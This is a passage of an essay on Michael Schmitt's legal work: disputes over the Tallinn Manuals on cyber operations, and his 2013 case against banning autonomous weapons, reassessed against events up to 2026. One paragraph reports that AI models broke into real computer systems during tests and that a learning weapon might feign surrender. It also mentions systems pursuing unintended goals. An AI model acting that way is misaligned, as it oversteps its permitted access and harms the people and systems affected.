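The members of the first group worked at universities, institutes and armed forces in Europe, North America and Australia. Two of the three observers came from NATO and the US military. The group regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. Critics concluded that the manual presented a Western view of the law as universal.

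Schmitt defended the choice of manuals on the practical grounds that lawyers generally find those four especially useful, all four are public, and members of the group had helped to write each of them. The last reason does not answer the concern that a small group of experts was relying on its own work.

The second edition had a broader group of experts, including scholars from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. According to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*, most of the states at a meeting on the drafts were neither Western nor members of NATO, among them Mexico and Brazil. But the delegations could only comment, and the experts made the decisions. Most of the rules on armed conflict also remained the work of the first group. So the criticism has lost much of its force for peacetime law, but less for the law of war.

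### Did the rules run ahead of states?

Customary law forms when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. States conduct most of their cyber operations in secret and had said little about the law, so there was little custom to restate. Schmitt acknowledged in the first manual that it would be "an exaggeration" to call every assertion in it incontrovertible.

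In 1999 Schmitt was willing to extend the UN Charter's ban on force to new kinds of cyber harm, because lawyers may interpret a treaty in light of changed circumstances. He would not extend the parallel ban in customary law beyond operations that directly injure people or damage property, because states had not yet done or said anything to support doing so. Such evidence was still scarce in 2013, but he and his colleagues presented their rules as customary law except where they cited a treaty.

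In *Law of Cyber Warfare*, Schmitt defended the project by explaining that, because state practice was scarce, the experts had confined themselves to the law as it stood and had ruled out speculation about where it was going. On this view, old rules cover new technology unless states decide otherwise, so the ban on attacking hospitals applies to cyber attacks even before one has happened. This is convincing where everyone accepts the old rule, but less so where lawyers dispute whether the rule exists.

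The sharpest dispute of that kind concerns sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Rule 4 of the second manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. If a foreign intelligence service destroys the data on a ministry's computers and demands nothing, the operation may fall short of a use of force, and it may not be unlawful intervention either, because intervention requires coercion. Whether the victim has a legal complaint may then depend on whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right or only a principle behind other rules. If it is a rule, the operation can still be illegal, and the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise break the law.

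The rule also restricts states that believe their cause is just. A government that wants to delete a terrorist group's files from a server in a third country would need that country's consent or some other legal justification. In 2017 Gary Corn, then the senior judge advocate at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued that states had never accepted such a rule for cyber operations. Schmitt and Liis Vihul, the manual's managing editor, replied that states and courts had long treated sovereignty as a rule that states can breach. In 1986, for instance, the International Court of Justice found that American flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty.

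In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, sided with the doubters and said that current international law contains no such rule. France and the Netherlands took the opposite position in 2019, as did the African Union in 2024. Even governments that accept the rule disagree about how much harm an operation must cause to violate it. The experts had also disagreed about operations that neither damage equipment nor stop it from working.

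In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the Israeli lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany tested the manuals against what states did in eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared, including the hacking of Sony Pictures and of the Democratic National Committee. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that governments had an uneven interest in making the law more certain. Vague law suits a state that hacks others as well as being hacked. Efrony and Shany thought, however, that the need for joint responses might eventually make the rules more attractive. Their evidence counts against any claim that states had adopted the manual by 2018, but it doesn't show that governments that kept quiet about the law had rejected it.

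Governments have said more since then. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that 37 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026. That is fewer than one in five UN members. On sovereignty, most governments that have taken a clear position agree with the manual.

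Schmitt can fairly say that the experts read the law correctly, but a critic can answer that government lawyers adopted a ready-made rule from the standard reference book, so that the book helped create the custom it was supposed to restate. The published positions cannot show which of them is right. In 2010 Schmitt had accused courts and campaigners of presenting the law they wanted as existing law, and his own project is open to a milder version of that charge on sovereignty. Unlike them, the project consulted more than 50 delegations before it published the rules.

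### Tallinn Manual 3.0

In 2021 the centre launched a five-year project to produce a third edition, revising the existing rules in light of what states have since done and said. Schmitt told the University of Reading that the manual had to remain "an accurate reflection of the current state of the law" to stay useful to governments. The CCDCOE also invited experts worldwide to comment on the second edition through an online tool. Like the earlier editions, the new one will not be binding.

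Schmitt is again the director, and he shares the general editorship with Vihul and with Marko Milanovic, a colleague at Reading who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on cyber-enabled crimes. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

The five years end in 2026, but the manual has not appeared. Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a biographical page from this year, still calls the project "ongoing". The CCDCOE's call for contributions gives no publication date, and its 2025 news list has no announcement about the third edition, although it does include new guidance for states writing their own legal positions.

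## Assessing a new weapon: how he came to write on autonomous weapons

In 2012, with the first Tallinn Manual almost ready for print, Schmitt turned to autonomous weapons, another technology for which states had written few rules. He came to the subject through air warfare. That year he published an article on the debate over armed drones, which he thought was full of errors of law and fact. He mainly objected that critics treated the Predator drone as an illegal weapon because of how forces sometimes used it.

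Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army officer who taught international law in Schmitt's department at the Naval War College, wrote on autonomy before Schmitt did, publishing an article on fully autonomous targeting in October 2012. A 2010 manual on air and missile warfare had also touched on the subject. It stated that the sensors and programs of an autonomous system must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

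Two documents published in November 2012 brought the question to a wider public. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised systems to defend bases and vehicles against sudden missile attacks, but not to select people as targets. It also allowed fully autonomous systems to do non-lethal work such as jamming. Anything beyond that needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of armed conflict and that governments should ban them.

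In February, Schmitt (2013) replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a ban on autonomous weapons was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". He and Human Rights Watch had already argued in print over Iraq in 2003. In May, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) expanded the reply in *Out of the Loop* and added the military case for such weapons. They argued that a single remotely piloted Predator needed at least 55 people to operate it, that an enemy could jam its link to the pilot, and that future combat might move too fast for any human operator. They expected these pressures to make the United States stop keeping a human in each decision to kill.

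### Is the weapon itself illegal?

Military lawyers review new weapons as well as planned attacks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's intended use, not every way a soldier might misuse it. Schmitt therefore asked first whether a weapon is unlawful per se, and then whether a particular use is lawful. He thought *Losing Humanity* had treated the two questions as one.

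A weapon is unlawful per se if it makes soldiers suffer in ways that serve no military purpose. This rule concerns what happens to the person hit, so it doesn't matter whether a human or a computer chose the target. If an autonomous aircraft carried bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot find, the bombs would make it illegal.

A weapon is also unlawful per se if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective. Schmitt used the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, as a comparison. Firing Scuds at cities was illegal because they were too inaccurate to hit a particular target there. But an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was a lawful weapon.

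The last ground is that the attacker cannot control the weapon's effects even if it hits its target, which rules out biological weapons. Schmitt added the example of an autonomous cyber weapon whose malicious code is likely to spread from a military network into civilian ones.

Autonomy by itself does not make a weapon fail any of these tests, and Schmitt thought that few autonomous systems would.

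### A desert, a road and a city

Suppose an army buys an armed robot that can find large vehicles but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, or an army truck from a bus.

The army may use the robot in a remote stretch of desert that contains only an enemy tank formation, because there are no civilians there for it to mistake for soldiers. Something must keep the robot in that area, such as a short range or a programmed boundary. Schmitt and Thurnher thought it arguably needs a time limit too, because few places are always free of civilians. The duty to take precautions still applies, so if a drone could first confirm where the tanks are, and the army can spare one, the army must send it.

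Using the robot on a road that army convoys share with civilian traffic is unlawful, even though the robot itself is still a lawful weapon. A commander who knowingly sends it there commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack.

A robot that cannot tell combatants from civilians in a city is unlawful per se if its makers designed it only to attack people in cities. If they designed it for the desert and a commander sends it into a city anyway, the weapon remains lawful, but the commander has committed a crime.

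This reasoning is sound within limits, and it answers the claim that every such weapon must be illegal. But it relies heavily on the purpose that a manufacturer or ministry declares, so a robot sold for "open terrain" will pass a review that the same robot would fail if sold for street fighting. It is also more permissive than the wording of the 2010 air warfare manual, which required the system itself to be able to distinguish. Somebody also has to establish that the desert is empty, because herders and smugglers use deserts too.

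### Setting the limits in advance

Few wars are fought in empty deserts, so the more important case is a system that can distinguish civilians from soldiers only imperfectly. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt read this rule as allowing some doubt, up to the point where a reasonable attacker would hesitate.

He suggested that programmers could express doubt as a number. If the sensors detect someone the size of a child, the probability that the target is a combatant falls, and if they detect someone firing a weapon, it rises. Humans would set the level of doubt at which the system must hold its fire, and could accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. A machine would also have the advantage over a soldier that it need not protect itself, so its programmers could make it wait until somebody shoots at it.

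Proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, is harder for a machine to assess. A computer can estimate the harm, because armed forces already estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. But military advantage changes with the course of the war. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front. Human Rights Watch argued that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment this takes, and Schmitt agreed that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of their own in the near future.

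He answered that humans should make the judgment beforehand. For each type of target, they would set the greatest civilian harm the system may cause. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Under that limit, a system that finds a tank beside a farmhouse and estimates that three people are in the house would hold its fire or ask its operator for guidance. The limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. An operator might raise it for a concentration of tanks heading for the front and lower it once the enemy is close to defeat. More advanced systems might adjust it themselves, within rules that humans had programmed.

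Schmitt and Thurnher compared these limits to rules of engagement. The limits are sensible as a safeguard, but they work less well as a substitute for judgment during the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged that the longer a system operates after its last human programming, the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it, because civilians move and the military situation changes. They also noted that commanders are less likely to be able to adjust a system once it is under water or in an area of heavy jamming. Yet jamming was one of their main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, so the limit would be hardest to correct where armies need such weapons most. A limit per tank also does not cap total civilian deaths. Fifty robots that each stay within it could kill fifty civilians in an afternoon, and a human would still have to decide whether that was excessive.

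Schmitt thought that precautions in attack were the key to the controversy, and faulted *Losing Humanity* for leaving them out. Among weapons that would serve the military purpose equally well, an attacker must choose the one likely to do the least harm to civilians. If a piloted drone would kill fewer civilians than an autonomous one, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator, the law already forbids using the autonomous one. The rule can also favour an autonomous weapon. If such a weapon would be more precise, banning it would leave commanders free to use a more harmful one, as long as the harm was proportionate. This is his best argument against a complete ban, but it depends on comparative evidence, which he acknowledged in 2013 did not yet exist.

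### Are humans better?

Human Rights Watch also argued that machines lack compassion and cannot read a person's intentions. Schmitt replied that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, and that emotion drives atrocities as well as restraining them.

He supported this with two cases of human error. One was the 1994 shootdown of the two Black Hawks over northern Iraq. The F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters even after a close visual pass, and the crew of a radar aircraft monitoring the area also made mistakes. The shootdown happened during Operation Provide Comfort, which Schmitt advised at some point, though not necessarily at that time. In the other case, in 1988, the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an approaching Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down.

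Both cases show that human control does not guarantee a correct identification, but not that a machine acting alone would have done better. On the *Vincennes* the computer was advising a crew, so that case supports clearer displays at least as much as it supports removing the crew. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller took up the same line of argument in an exchange with critics from 2023 to 2025. He argued that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly.

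The dispute over accountability is harder to settle with examples. Human Rights Watch asked whom a court could punish when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Schmitt answered that a human always programs the system and decides to launch it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is an operator who sends it where he knows it cannot tell civilians from lawful targets. Their commanders are also guilty if they knew, or in some cases should have known, and did nothing to stop it.

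These answers cover people who knew, or should have known, what the system would do, but not cases where a system passes its tests, is used in a suitable place and then does something nobody foresaw. According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, a report on a meeting that the National University of Singapore held in April 2026, lawyers still disagreed about such cases. One speaker, Mun-eon Park, pointed out that command responsibility assumes human subordinates, and proposed insurance and compensation for victims where guilt is hard to prove. Another, Drexx Laggui, argued that investigators can still trace responsibility through the decisions to buy, test and deploy the system.

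Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The briefing covers systems that advise humans, and the group addresses autonomous weapons in a separate call for a treaty. But the briefing's argument also affects Schmitt's proposal, because that proposal relies on humans to set sensible limits. Human Rights Watch argues that people tend to defer to a computer's output and often cannot see how the computer reached it. It adds that an army that chooses a faster way of selecting targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not checking them.

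That last point is persuasive. Schmitt had excused hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 because the leaders kept moving, which was not the attackers' doing, but an army that speeds up its own procedure has a weaker excuse.

### The premises of 2013 in 2026

Schmitt argued that a ban on autonomous weapons was premature because no such weapon had "even left the drawing board". Human Rights Watch now names several that use AI in critical functions, including Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and, reportedly, the Kargu-2 in Libya. It also lists Israel's Harpy, which searches for radars and attacks them. The Harpy dates from the 1990s, so Schmitt's claim was doubtful even when he made it. His two-stage test does not depend on that claim.

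He also wrote that robots "will not 'go rogue'". He accepted that they might malfunction, like a missile that loses its guidance, but thought the one real risk was that an enemy might tamper with them. That describes machines that follow fixed instructions fairly well, but systems that learn can also find methods nobody programmed. At the Singapore workshop, Dora Velenczei warned that a weapon trained by trial and error might learn that feigning surrender works, which would be a war crime if a soldier did it to kill an enemy. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged that its models had acted recklessly when they broke into real computer systems during tests, although these were software agents and not weapons. Schmitt's two categories, malfunction and tampering, now look too narrow, even though none of this requires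 a machine to take on "a life of its own", an idea he dismissed as a Hollywood invention.

Weapons reviews are a less certain safeguard than Schmitt suggested. He wrote that customary law obliges every state to review a new weapon before using it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that the United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Buchan, a colleague of Schmitt's at Reading, also cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries are known to conduct such reviews. He finds a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them in the general obligation to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, so Schmitt's conclusion may still hold on a different basis. But developers cannot always explain why an AI system acts as it does, which makes any review harder.

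Schmitt's political forecast has proved more accurate, though only in part. He thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons were better understood, but 98 states supported a legally binding instrument at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Government experts will instead keep drafting a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

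### A manual on AI in warfare

Schmitt now works on the same questions with a large group. He and Sean Watts lead a West Point project to write an expert manual on AI in warfare for commanders and their legal advisers, and drafting began on 15 January 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Partner institutions have held workshops on subjects including war at sea, cyber operations, and chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The Strauss Center in Texas held one with AI companies in May 2025, and Schmitt spoke on a panel about AI-enabled operations at American University that September.

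Watts told the Singapore workshop that the project had started with lethal autonomous weapons and then widened to other military AI, including tools that support human decisions. It now includes systems that the 2013 articles did not cover, which suggest targets or predict civilian harm but leave the decision to attack to a human. Watts listed four problems for the drafters: how people and machines work together, how the law should classify data, how to deal with systems whose reasoning nobody can see, and how an enemy might exploit the systems' weaknesses.

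The method, including the planned consultation of states, resembles that of the Tallinn Manuals. Watts said it also includes a "red team" of reviewers assigned to attack the draft. This should help with a weakness of the 2013 articles, in which Schmitt and Thurnher chose both the objections and the replies.

The drafters are already hearing objections to Schmitt's older position. Jonathan Kwik, one of the drafters, told the Singapore workshop that lawyers must examine an AI system's design, training data and testing, not only the moment of attack. He also warned that systems may pursue goals that humans did not intend. Another speaker, Zhixiong Huang, argued that existing law is insufficient and that states need a new treaty.

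The concern that the first Tallinn Manual was too Western may also be raised again. Most of the partners the Lieber Institute names are American or European, many of them military colleges, although the National University of Singapore is also a partner. Participants from Southeast Asia asked the drafters to take account of their governments' practice.

The Lieber Institute expects the work to run into 2027, but NUS CIL lists the manual under 2028, the year the UN experts' drafting mandate ends.
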